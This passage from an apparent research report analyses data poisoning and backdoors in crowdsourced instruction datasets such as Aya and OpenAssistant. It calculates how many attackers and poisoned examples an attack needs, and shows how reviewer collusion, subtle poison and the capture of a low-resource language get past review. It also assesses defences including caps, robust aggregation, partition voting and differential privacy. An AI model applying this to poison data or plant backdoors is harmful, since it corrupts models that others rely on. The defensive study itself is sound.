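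Losing 93% of the pairs might reduce the dataset's usefulness by less than 93%. Singh and colleagues cite several studies in which a small set of good instructions produced a better model than a much larger set. But a cap removes pairs regardless of quality, and the contributors it affects most may be the best ones.

A flat cap on contributions per person can exclude most of what trusted members write. *Voices from the Frontier* (2024) reports that the 75 users at the highest trust level on OpenAI's developer forum had written 25,403 posts, about 339 each, while the 26,998 users at the lowest level had written 37,156, about 1.4 each. A cap of 10 posts per user would have kept at most 3% of the top group's posts. The comparison is partly circular because the forum awards trust for taking part, but an organiser whose best volunteers are also the busiest would have the same problem.

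In other communities, a cap would affect very few people. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The median person had posted once, and only 32 had posted more than 50 times. The top 2% began at about five posts, so a cap of 10 would have affected fewer than one person in 50. Attackers who filled their caps would also have stood out. A low cap would probably suit a dataset that collects a conversation or two from each of many people, but it would not suit one that relies on a few committed translators.

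### How bans would change the numbers

Kilcher and colleagues report that OpenAssistant banned users for posting answers generated by ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. Moderators could remove everything a user had written.

Bans can greatly increase the number of malicious contributors an attack needs. Suppose a project bans anyone after a single rejection and deletes all their earlier examples. If reviewers judge each example independently, a person who submits k poisoned examples keeps them all with probability aᵏ and otherwise keeps none, so the expected number kept is k·aᵏ. When a is 0.2, the attacker does best by submitting only one example, which yields 0.2 examples on average. An attack with T = 250 then needs 1,250 people, compared with 125 without bans. When a is 0.9, the best strategy is to submit nine or ten examples, and the attack needs 72 people instead of 28.

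Few projects could be this strict, because honest people have work rejected too. A banned attacker may also return under another name, in which case the 1,250 would be accounts rather than people.

### How a small group can capture one language

A project with few attackers overall can still lose control of its data in one language, because attackers choose which language to work in and have no reason to spread themselves evenly.

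Broad degradation shows this most clearly because it depends on a share of the data. For this kind of attack, T in the formula becomes p·n, where n is the number of examples in the language and p is the share that must be poisoned to do serious damage. If p is 25%, the lowest contamination level that Scaria and colleagues tested, attacking all of Aya would take the output of about 750 average users. Kurdish, the smallest language in the dataset, has 79 pairs, so an attack would take 20, which one average user could easily write. A cap of 10 pairs per user would raise the number of users needed to two.

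The harm those 20 pairs would do is uncertain. Scaria and colleagues corrupted answers across a whole dataset. If only one language is poisoned, a model trained on many might learn enough from the others to resist the poison. But if the pretrained model has seen little Kurdish, it may depend more heavily on the 79 pairs.

A backdoor does not take fewer poisoned examples in a small language. Fifty poisoned pairs would be 63% of the Kurdish data. They would be obvious to an independent Kurdish speaker who read the data, but a small language may not have an independent reviewer. Aya's annotators reviewed other annotators in the same language, so the sole contributors in Zulu and Sindhi had no peers to check their work. Outside help is also scarce. Marivate (2026) describes the expertise needed to evaluate language systems in low-resource languages as severely strained and unevenly distributed.

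A language needed only 50 contributions to be included in Aya, which made capture even easier because one person could have added a new language and written all of its data. In the 12 languages where the five most active people wrote everything, three attackers could have been a majority of the contributors. In the median language, which had 15 annotators, eight attackers would be a majority. Those eight would be only 0.5% of the 1,456 people on record, but no robust aggregation rule applied to that language alone could guarantee a bounded error.

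OpenAssistant's smallest languages were just as exposed. Its data card lists 19 messages in Slovak, 59 in Esperanto, 66 in Greek and 72 in Persian. The average volunteer wrote 11 messages, which would be more than half of the Slovak data. Two such volunteers could write over a quarter of the data in any of the other three languages.

A flat cap protects these languages poorly and may remove them. With a cap of 10, Zulu and Sindhi would each have kept ten pairs and missed the minimum of 50. The other languages with five or fewer contributors could have reached 50 only if five people had each supplied ten. An organiser who wanted to keep such languages could publish how many people contributed to each, so that developers could decide whether to train on data from one unknown contributor.

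The same calculation applies to the questions on a single subject, such as one medicine or one programming library. These subsets are harder to protect because nobody has a complete list of them. An organiser could at least calculate N separately for each language and for the subjects where bad answers would be most dangerous.

### How reliable the inputs are

The contribution counts are measurements, and organisers know c if they enforce a cap. But if each attacker runs three accounts, the number of people needed falls to about a third. The acceptance rate is a guess until an organiser tests reviewers with planted examples, and the values of 1 and 0.2 are only illustrations. Researchers have measured T only for a handful of behaviours and models, so applying it to a new dataset is also a guess.

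Errors in these guesses change the answer proportionally. If T is half as large as the organiser thinks, or reviewers miss twice as many poisoned examples, half as many attackers are enough.

Because c·a is only an average, a smaller group can also succeed by luck. With a cap of 10 and a = 0.2, 125 attackers submit 1,250 examples and have about an even chance of getting 250 accepted. With 113 attackers, the chance is still about 4%. At T = 50, the formula gives 25 attackers, but 20 would succeed about 5% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers judge each example independently. If a reviewer who misses one poisoned example tends to miss similar ones, small groups have a better chance.

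The organiser also needs a safety margin in case attackers choose their poisoned examples well. Souly and colleagues drew the poisoned examples for their Llama experiments at random from a larger pool. Muhamed and colleagues selected the strongest examples for tiny datasets, but nobody appears to have measured how far this would lower T in a large dataset that a developer uses once. The size of the margin is therefore a matter of judgement.

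One reasonable starting point is 20, the number of unselected examples that was enough for GPT-3.5-turbo at a high learning rate. Halving it to allow for selection gives a planning value of T = 10. At that value, a project with a cap of 10 examples per contributor tolerates no attackers if its reviewers catch nothing, and four if they let through a fifth of the poisoned examples.

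## Training methods that limit each contributor's influence

If a project can still tolerate only a few attackers with caps and reviewers in place, the organiser can also change the training to reduce each contributor's effect on the model, for example by using robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum. For language models, researchers have mostly tested these rules in federated instruction tuning, where each participant fine-tunes a copy of the model on their own examples and sends the server only the changed parameters. An organiser who stores contributor identities could imitate this by training a separate copy on each contributor's examples.

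### Robust aggregation on a language model

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave ten participants 500 examples each. Seven participants' examples were ordinary conversations from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection. The other three participants were malicious, and their examples were harmful requests with answers that complied, either taken from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or generated with a language model. The attack had no trigger because the attackers wanted the model to comply with harmful requests from anyone.

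The researchers trained Llama2-7B for 100 rounds, with three of the ten participants in each round. They compared plain averaging with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and three rules that remove or down-weight suspicious participants (DnC, FoolsGold and Residual). They also tried a repair step after training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely, as rated by an automated judge.

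| Honest data | Attack data | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, best of six rules | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat | generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| WildChat | generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

The paper's abstract lists the largest improvement as 4 percentage points for existing defences and 69 for the repair step, but the detailed results include improvements of 5.4 and 71.7 points. The existing defences have more mixed results on a cruder measure, which searches the answers for set phrases. With two attackers in ten, DnC raised the safety score on this measure from 36% to 57%, but with one attacker it lowered the score from 55% to 48%.

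The test was harder for the rules than "three attackers in ten" suggests. When a server draws three participants at random from these ten, attackers are the majority in 18% of rounds, and no rule can protect those rounds. Krum's guarantee also requires at least five participants to withstand one attacker. But attacker majorities cannot fully explain the poor results, because Krum and DnC still did worse than plain averaging when only one of the ten participants was an attacker and a majority was impossible.

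Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest and malicious participants both mainly taught the model to answer questions directly and in detail. When they compared participants' updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group, and Krum wrongly excluded two honest participants. The attackers probably also contributed more data about harmful requests than the honest participants did. They had 1,500 such requests between them, while most honest conversations were about other subjects and did little to teach the model to refuse.

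In the repair step, the server fine-tuned the finished model on 1,000 more examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. For the results in the table, an outside language model wrote these examples. The repaired models were safer than models that nobody had attacked, and they lost at most 0.3 points on a ten-point test of helpfulness. The repair worked when 10% to 40% of contributors were attackers. It suits this attack because organisers already know that a model should refuse harmful requests. It would be much less useful against a backdoor whose trigger and behaviour they cannot guess.

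### Poison inside honest participants' data

Robust rules can stop a backdoor if only a minority of participants hold poisoned examples. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, divided question-answering data among ten honest participants, some of whom had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. These made up 10% of each affected participant's data and taught the model to add a malicious link to its answer when the question contained a trigger, such as the word "Firstly". Krum and another rule, FreqFed, kept the attack success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the participants were affected, but failed beyond that point.

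An attacker can also spread the poison thinly across everyone's data. With plain averaging, poisoning 2% of every participant's data gave an attack success rate above 70%, and poisoning 6% gave about 95%. Every update then contains a similar small push towards the backdoor, so none looks unusual enough for a filter to remove.

This could happen in a community project whose participants are companies or local groups that each collect data from the public, or in one where volunteers edit each other's work, as in Aya. An attacker who edits one example from each of 50 people could leave 50 poisoned examples attributed to 50 honest contributors. The organiser can prevent this by attributing each edited example to both its editor and its original author.

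Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, look for poisoned examples instead of malicious participants. Their method runs once, before training:

1. Each participant computes a gradient for every example, using a small part of the model, and converts it into frequencies, because poisoned and clean examples tend to differ more clearly in that form.
2. The participant groups similar examples and sends the centre of the largest group to the server.
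3. The server groups these centres, averages the largest group and sends the result back.
4. Each participant groups their examples again and keeps only those in the same group as the server's centre.

In the main tests, 25 participants each had 10% poisoned data. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean each left the success rate above 90% in at least 12 of the 16. An organiser who holds all the data could group the whole dataset at once. This should be easier, because small local samples were one of the main difficulties.

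It is unclear whether this would work with much less poison. In a dataset the size of Aya, 50 poisoned examples are 0.02% of the data and might not form a recognisable group. The attacks in these tests also taught the model to add the same sentence every time, which probably made the poisoned gradients unusually alike. *FedGraph* (October 2026), which proposes another aggregation rule, still describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

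### Letting separately trained models vote

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attackers submit, whereas a defence that stops the attacks researchers have tried may fail against a new one. The organiser divides the contributors into groups, trains a separate model on each group's examples and decides every answer by a vote among the models. Each contributor belongs to only one group, so a malicious account can corrupt only one model.

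Suppose 250 models vote on whether a message is abusive. 190 vote no, 40 vote yes and 20 are unsure. The most damaging thing a corrupted model can do is switch from "no" to "yes", which narrows the gap by two votes. After 74 switches, "no" still wins by 116 to 114, but one more produces a tie. In general, if the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the result survives k corrupted models as long as

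V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) developed this method for image classifiers. It assigned each example to a partition by a fixed rule that depended only on the example. With their version, the result above would survive 74 poisoned examples, but two attackers who each submitted Aya's average of 68 pairs could exceed that. If the organiser applies the rule to account names instead, the result survives 74 malicious accounts, however much each one submits.

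The guarantee assumes that one attacker is enough to corrupt a model, which may be too pessimistic. If a backdoor needs 50 poisoned examples and the project accepts ten examples per person, it takes five attackers to corrupt one model and 375 to corrupt 75. Five attackers would be enough to corrupt an ordinary model trained on all the data. The 375 figure is only an estimate, because a model trained on less data may take fewer poisoned examples to corrupt.

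The method also protects against backdoors, even if the organiser does not know the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool the models when they are trained on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column shows how many poisoned images the method could tolerate while still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images.

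| Training data | Partitions | Accuracy | Poisoned images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

More partitions allow a larger majority but also make each model less accurate, so the votes are more divided. For the digits, the larger majority mattered more. For the photographs, which are harder to classify, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection.

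The results for photographs were much better when attackers could change only the labels. All the models could then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 partitions, accuracy was 89.0% and the method tolerated 392 changed labels. Fine-tuning has a similar advantage if the organiser trusts the pretrained model, because every fine-tuned model starts from it.

Voting can therefore tolerate more attackers when each model needs less data. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, a dataset of N examples can train about N/n models, and attackers have to corrupt up to half of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can outperform partition aggregation by more than a constant factor.

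Voting has the same drawback for minorities as the median. If an organiser divided Aya's 1,456 recorded annotators among 250 models, only one model would see the Zulu data, since one person wrote all of it. The other 249 could outvote that model on every Zulu question. A language with 15 annotators would reach at most 15 of the 250 models. The organiser could group annotators by language first, but a language with 15 annotators could then tolerate at most seven attackers, even if its models all agreed.

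### Why voting works better for labels than for text

Models that agree on an answer may still word it differently. Suppose the 250 models each write a sentence naming the capital of Bahia. Nearly all might name Salvador, but the most common wording might get only 12 votes and the next most common nine. That vote can tolerate only one corrupted model, compared with 74 for the vote on the abusive message.

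Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, reduce this problem by having the models vote on one token at a time and then all continue from the winning token. A change to an early token affects everything after it, so an answer is only as secure as its closest vote. Voting also slows generation, because every model has to vote before any can continue.

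A stability guarantee means that attackers cannot change any token, while a validity guarantee means that they cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the vote of 190 to 40, attackers promoting an answer that no model had chosen would start from zero votes, so the vote would withstand 94 corrupted models instead of 74.

Ghitu and Wicker got their strongest results on a task that resembles labelling, in which a model had to choose the right software tool for a request from the 150 most common tools in a dataset. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, 100 to each. For the median request, attackers would have had to corrupt at least 249 copies to change the chosen tool. Together, the copies chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee covers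 only changes to the chosen tool, so it applies even when that tool is wrong.

Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took about 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the copies share the rest of the computation, which made requests about six times faster. But accuracy fell to 54%, and the median number of copies attackers would have to corrupt fell to 163.

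The guarantees for free text were much weaker. The researchers trained 20 copies of each of three small models on people's preferences between answers. With one poisoned record, they could guarantee only the first six tokens of an answer on average, or eight with a more elaborate voting system. With nine, the most that 20 copies can tolerate, they could guarantee about one token at best. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned record and eight or nine tokens with nine records. These guarantees were longer assuming that an attack fails unless it succeeds on several prompts in a row.

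In practice, voting can protect free text much better than it is guaranteed to. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model but at most 6% on the 20 copies. Each copy was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may have been too few to teach it the behaviour.

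### Differential privacy for each contributor

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. It does this by making sure that nobody's data changes the model much, and this also limits what an attacker can do. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, study a version that protects all of a contributor's data together. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one includes an extra contributor. A training method M has contributor-level differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models,

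Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise in training. A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small extra allowance that can be ignored at first. S can be any set of models, including all models with a particular backdoor, so the guarantee covers backdoors the organiser has never thought of.

Each malicious contributor can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k of them can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.5 and training on honest data alone would have a 0.1% chance of producing a model with some dangerous behaviour. Ten attackers can multiply that chance by at most e⁵, or about 148, which would raise it to 14.8%. With 14 attackers the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

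The same reasoning applies to attacks that degrade the model broadly. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε training examples to multiply a model's expected loss by τ. With contributor-level privacy, the same proof gives a minimum number of contributors. For example, if ε is 0.5, increasing the expected loss tenfold takes at least five contributors. The attacks they tried on small models did less damage than this limit allows, so the real protection may be stronger.

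To train a model in this way, Chua and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Choose a random batch of contributors.
2. Average the gradients of a few examples from each one.
3. Shorten any contributor's average that is longer than a fixed length.
4. Average the results across contributors, add random noise and update the model.

Clipping each contributor's gradient limits how far one person can push the model, and adding noise hides much of the remaining influence. Another option is to cap the number of examples each person can contribute and use ordinary differential privacy, which protects single examples. In the simplest formula, a cap of c examples turns an example-level ε into a contributor-level ε of cε. Under this formula, a contributor-level ε of 0.5 with a cap of ten requires an example-level ε of 0.05, although more careful calculations allow a larger value.

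The noise makes the model worse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 125-million-parameter model, on Enron emails. As with Aya's contributors, some senders supplied far more than others, with a median of two emails and a maximum of 5,049. The table shows the results with up to ten emails per sender, alongside the number of attackers tolerable at each ε for a risk that starts at 0.1%. Lower perplexity is better.

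| ε | Attackers tolerated if the risk must stay below 1% | Attackers tolerated if it must stay below 100% | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 13 | not tested |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| no privacy | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |

At an ε of 8, the model was already much worse than one trained without privacy, yet a single attacker could in theory make a harmful outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. Private training reduced quality much less on a dataset of book summaries, where an ε of 1 raised perplexity from 25.6 to 27.3.

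These figures leave out δ, which the noisy training method requires. With k attackers, δ adds at most δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the probability. In the example with ten attackers, a δ of 0.0001 would raise the limit from 14.8% to 17.1%.

Larger models seem to tolerate the noise better. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) used example-level privacy with an ε of about 7. On a text-generation task, the score rose from 38.5 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 43.8 for the largest, compared with 48.1 without privacy. The loss was smaller for a different model on a classification task, where accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.8%. The loss also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found the best balance when training adjusted all the parameters.

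Recent work has not removed the trade-off. *SafeLM* (2026) reports a significant loss of quality when ε is below 3, the range where the guarantee starts to be useful against several attackers. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), private training needs very large batches to produce a useful model, and each fine-tuned model in its experiments took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU. Large batches help because averaging over more people dilutes the noise. A community project cannot use a batch larger than its number of contributors, about 1,456 for Aya.

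More noise does not always give more protection. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) found that stronger privacy tightened the limit on how much damage attackers could do, but did not always make it easier to guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same. Too much noise can reduce the model's confidence so far that a small change alters its predictions.

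Choosing a large ε to keep the model useful can leave it open to attack. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious participant among ten made a model memorise other participants' secrets so that the attacker could extract them. The attack worked even against differential privacy with noise levels that kept the model useful. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows one participant a great deal of influence when ε is large.

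### Using a small trusted dataset

The limit of one half applies only if the organiser has only the contributors' data. If 500 contributors send 0 and another 500 send 100, the organiser can use a few trusted examples with values near 0 to decide which group to believe.

The same idea works when most contributors are malicious. If a tenth are honest, the attackers can form at most nine other groups of the same size, each posing as the honest one. The trainer then needs only enough trusted examples to pick the honest group out of about ten, which takes far less data than training a model from scratch. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant named this approach semi-verified learning in 2017.

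Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, apply it to gradients. In each round, the server:

1. finds the directions in which contributors' gradients differ most;
2. removes gradients that lie far out in those directions, and repeats this until the spread is small enough;
3. uses the trusted gradient in the few directions where contributors still disagree most, and the average of the remaining contributors' gradients in all the others.

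Let h be the honest share of contributors, n the number of examples each one holds, N_A the number of trusted examples and σ the spread of gradients between examples. If the attackers are a random selection of contributors, the error in the finished model is of the order

(σ/√h) · (1/√N_A + 1/√n).

The error grows as the honest share falls, but it has no breakdown point at one half. Reducing the share of honest contributors from 90% to 10% triples the error. If attackers can choose whom to corrupt, 1/√n becomes 1/√(hn). Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the underlying gradient estimates by more than a constant factor.

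Several conditions make this hard to apply to a language model. The number of contributors has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters divided by h. Even if fine-tuning adjusted only a million parameters and half the contributors were honest, this would require millions of contributors, whereas Aya had 2,997 registered users. The theory also assumes that honest contributors and the trusted set draw their examples from the same distribution, so an organiser could not use a trusted set in English and Portuguese to decide which Zulu speakers to believe. The attackers must also not know the trusted examples, so the organiser would have to keep them private.

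Ye and colleagues' repair step is a simpler way to use trusted data, since it needs only 1,000 examples and no minimum number of contributors. An organiser could also use trusted ratings to select examples before training. But trusted examples will almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so they give little direct evidence about how a model will behave when the trigger appears.

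## Reviewing contributions before training

Reviewing submissions before training is the most direct way to lower *a*, the share of poisoned examples that get into a dataset. It also protects developers who later train on the dataset without defences of their own. How well it works depends partly on how many reviewers are malicious, but more on whether poisoned examples look wrong to an honest reviewer.

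### How OpenAssistant and Aya reviewed submissions

OpenAssistant's volunteers reviewed each other's messages. A reviewer read a message and the conversation before it, marked whether the message was spam or broke the project's guidelines, and could rate its quality on several five-point scales. Kilcher and colleagues list settings that required three reviews of each prompt and reply, with an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If the score was the share of reviewers who approved, two approvals out of three were enough for a message to be accepted.

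Reviewers answered the full set of questions for every reply written in the assistant's role, but for only one in ten follow-up messages in the user's role. They answered just the mandatory questions for the rest. A backdoor's trigger would normally be in the user's messages, which reviewers checked least thoroughly.

Software deleted any reply that received more than four red flags. Volunteer moderators checked messages that reviewers had marked as breaking the guidelines, messages that users had reported, and the users who attracted the most complaints. The whole process removed 3,422 of the 74,781 messages in a sample, or 4.6%. An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages higher average scores than the retained ones, for example 1.39% against 0.18% for sexually explicit content.

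The process therefore removed some of the more toxic material, although Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content may remain. Even the deleted messages had low toxicity scores, and the researchers conclude that such scores are not enough on their own to decide what to exclude. A polite answer with a dangerous error would score close to zero. The comparison also can't be used to estimate a, because nobody planted poisoned examples to see how many would get through.

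Aya's review process was designed more to improve examples than to exclude them. Contributors gave existing pairs a thumbs up or down and could rewrite them. Other contributors then rated each rewritten pair against the original, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). These ratings counted toward a contributor's leaderboard score.

Neither low ratings nor rewriting removed a new pair from the dataset. According to Singh and colleagues, the dataset kept both the original and any edited version that changed at least five characters. A volunteer who corrected a poisoned pair would therefore have added a good example without removing the bad one.

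Colluding reviewers could also have recognised each other's work, because the review page showed the name of each pair's editor. Honest reviewers were more likely to approve longer examples (the correlation between length and approval was 0.27), so they may have been rewarding effort as well as accuracy.

### Majority review by three people

The value of a under majority review follows from two numbers. Suppose a share r of reviewers collude with the attackers and approve all poison, and honest reviewers fail to notice a share m of it. A randomly chosen reviewer then approves a poisoned example with probability

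q = r + (1 − r)·m,

and the probability that at least two out of three approve it is

a = 3q² − 2q³.

If 10% of reviewers collude and honest reviewers catch all the poison, q is 0.1 and only 2.8% of the poison passes. If honest reviewers instead miss 60% of the poison, q rises to 0.64 and 70% passes. Removing every colluder would then reduce that only to 65%.

| Poison that honest reviewers miss | No colluders | 10% collude | 30% collude |
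|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 44.0% | 61.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 80.9% |

Subtle poison is therefore a bigger problem than collusion unless colluders are very common. If an attack needs 50 poisoned examples and each person can submit at most 10, it takes 179 attackers when 2.8% of the poisoned examples are accepted and eight when 70% are. With the same subtle poison and no colluding reviewers, it still takes eight.

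Adding reviewers helps only if each one is more likely than not to reject the poison. With five reviewers instead of three, the 2.8% falls to 0.9%, but the 70% rises to 75%. Requiring all three reviewers to approve would reduce the 70% to 26%, but any one reviewer could then block an honest example. If honest reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good examples and the colluders reject all of them, 53% of good examples pass under the unanimous rule, compared with 91% under majority rule.

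The formula assumes that software assigns reviewers at random. OpenAssistant let users choose the type of task and add labels to any message they came across. If those extra labels counted towards acceptance, two colluders could have approved any message they chose.

Assigning reviewers at random gives less protection in languages with few annotators. Suppose five of the 15 annotators in Aya's median language are malicious, and three of the other 14 review each example. When a malicious annotator submits an example, at least two of its three reviewers will also be malicious 18% of the time. With eight malicious annotators, this happens half the time.

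Rankings have the same weakness. OpenAssistant asked three people to rank each set of replies and merged their rankings by counting, for each pair of replies, how many people preferred each one. If two of the three collude and submit the same ranking, they outvote the third on every pair, so the merged ranking matches theirs.

An organiser should not treat m as fixed, because harmful data can pass screening if an attacker makes enough attempts and learns from the rejections.

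### Choosing between groups of reviewers

Taking a majority vote on each example discards information about how the same reviewers voted on the others. The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses the ratings of all examples together, and it works even when most reviewers are malicious.

They assume that at least a share α of reviewers are reliable, meaning that their errors are independent and their ratings match the organiser's on average. (A weaker version allows some reliable reviewers to be harsher than others, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order.) The remaining reviewers can do anything, including collude. A share β of the items are good, and the organiser wants to select that many items. The average quality of the selection, on a scale from 0 to 1, should be at most ε below that of the best possible selection.

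The method has four steps:

1. **Collect sparse ratings.** Software assigns each reviewer a random set of items. Once the reviewers have finished, the organiser rates a few random items too. Attackers therefore cannot adapt their ratings to the organiser's.
2. **Fill in the gaps.** For each reviewer, an algorithm estimates which items they would have put in the top share β if they had rated everything. Two reviewers will rarely have rated the same item, so the algorithm cannot simply compare them. Instead it looks for a complete table, with a row for each reviewer, that fits the known ratings and in which many rows follow the same few patterns. Reliable reviewers agree with each other, so their rows come out nearly alike and form a large cluster.
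3. **Choose a cluster.** Attackers can form large clusters as well, but at most 1/α separate clusters of the required size can exist. The organiser's ratings reveal which cluster has good judgement. In practice, the algorithm picks the share α of rows that agree best with the organiser and averages them.
4. **Make the selection.** The algorithm turns the average into a list of items by a random draw, and draws again if the list does poorly on the organiser's ratings.

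The algorithm also limits each row to the same number of chosen items. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half of all items would have more influence than honest reviewers who thought only a tenth of them were good.

The organiser's own ratings are needed once reliable reviewers are a minority, for the same reason that no aggregation rule can work when half the contributors are malicious. Suppose that, of 1,000 reviewers, 400 are reliable and approve the good half of the items, 400 are attackers who approve the bad half and imitate the reliable reviewers' error rate, and 200 rate at random. The ratings would look the same if the good and bad halves were swapped. Only the organiser can tell which group is reliable, by reading some of the items on which the two groups disagree.

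Leaving out constant factors, the organiser has to rate

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

items, and each reviewer has to rate

1/(βα³ε⁴).

If half the items are good and the organiser allows an error of 10%, 1/(βε²) is 200. With 40% of reviewers reliable, the logarithm multiplies this by about four, so the organiser rates nearly 800 items. This number does not grow with the dataset, which makes the method attractive for preventing broad degradation in a large project.

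The method is much less useful against a backdoor. An error of 10% could leave 10,000 bad items among 100,000 selected ones. To hold them to 250, the organiser would need an ε of 0.0025. Even without the logarithm, 1/(βε²) would then be 320,000, so it would be quicker to read all 100,000 selected items. A better algorithm is unlikely to help much, because Steinhardt and colleagues show that the organiser's share of the work is already close to the minimum when reliable reviewers are no more common than good items.

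The reviewers' workload is even less realistic. If 40% of reviewers are reliable, the formula requires 312,500 ratings from each reviewer, more than the number of pairs in Aya. If 90% are reliable, it requires about 27,000. OpenAssistant's volunteers supplied about 34 each. These figures assume equal numbers of reviewers and items, and the workload grows in proportion if there are more items than reviewers. Steinhardt and colleagues think their formula can probably be improved. The improvement they hope for would reduce the workload at 40% reliable to about 230 ratings each.

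Later work reduces some of these demands but adds others. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that if each reviewer rates ten random items and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, just over one reviewer in 1,024 needs to be reliable. The number of items the organiser has to check does not grow with the dataset. However, if each reviewer rates r of the n items, the method needs more than nʳ reviewers. Even at two ratings each, a dataset of 10,000 items would need more than 100 million reviewers.

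*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes a more practical method for yes-or-no questions. If a large enough majority of workers agree on an answer, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise the organiser answers the question, and the algorithm removes everyone who got it wrong, including a few honest people. Attackers therefore have to answer these questions correctly to stay in the project. An organiser could apply this principle without the rest of the theory by personally checking the examples reviewers disagree on.

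None of these methods can catch poison that the organiser would approve, because they identify reviewers who share the organiser's judgement, which may be wrong about a subtle example.

### What automatic filters catch

Automatic filters can check far more examples than volunteers can, but they also have trouble with poison that looks ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea tested several filters on an attack designed to make a model leak other contributors' data. The attacker submits normal questions and answers on the dataset's subject, plus examples that teach the model to write a question on a given topic when asked. After training, the attacker asks the model for questions on many topics, and some of the responses are near copies of other people's submissions.

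With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 honest ones, the share of honest questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. On a different dataset, it rose from 1.9% to 5.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect varied widely between combinations of model and dataset. With 100 poisoned examples, leakage from the second dataset rose from 1.2% to 5.5% in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but leakage from the first dataset rose only from 2.3% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

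In the main experiments, the models learned to predict prompts as well as answers. Training on answers alone, as OpenAssistant did, reduced the leakage, but poisoning still increased it in most cases. When a hosted chatbot produced the answers and attackers could write only the prompts, the attack was usually weaker. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, 100 poisoned examples raised leakage to 3.5% instead of 8.4%.

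Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text, applying each to the questions, the answers and both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each pair. The data contained 100 poisoned examples and the same 5,040 honest ones. Five of the ten tests found none of the poisoned examples.

The best filter, which looked for unusual answers, found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.378 out of 1. Another filter found 40% of the poisoned examples, but 98% of the examples it flagged were honest. The language model found 4% and was no more accurate than picking examples at random.

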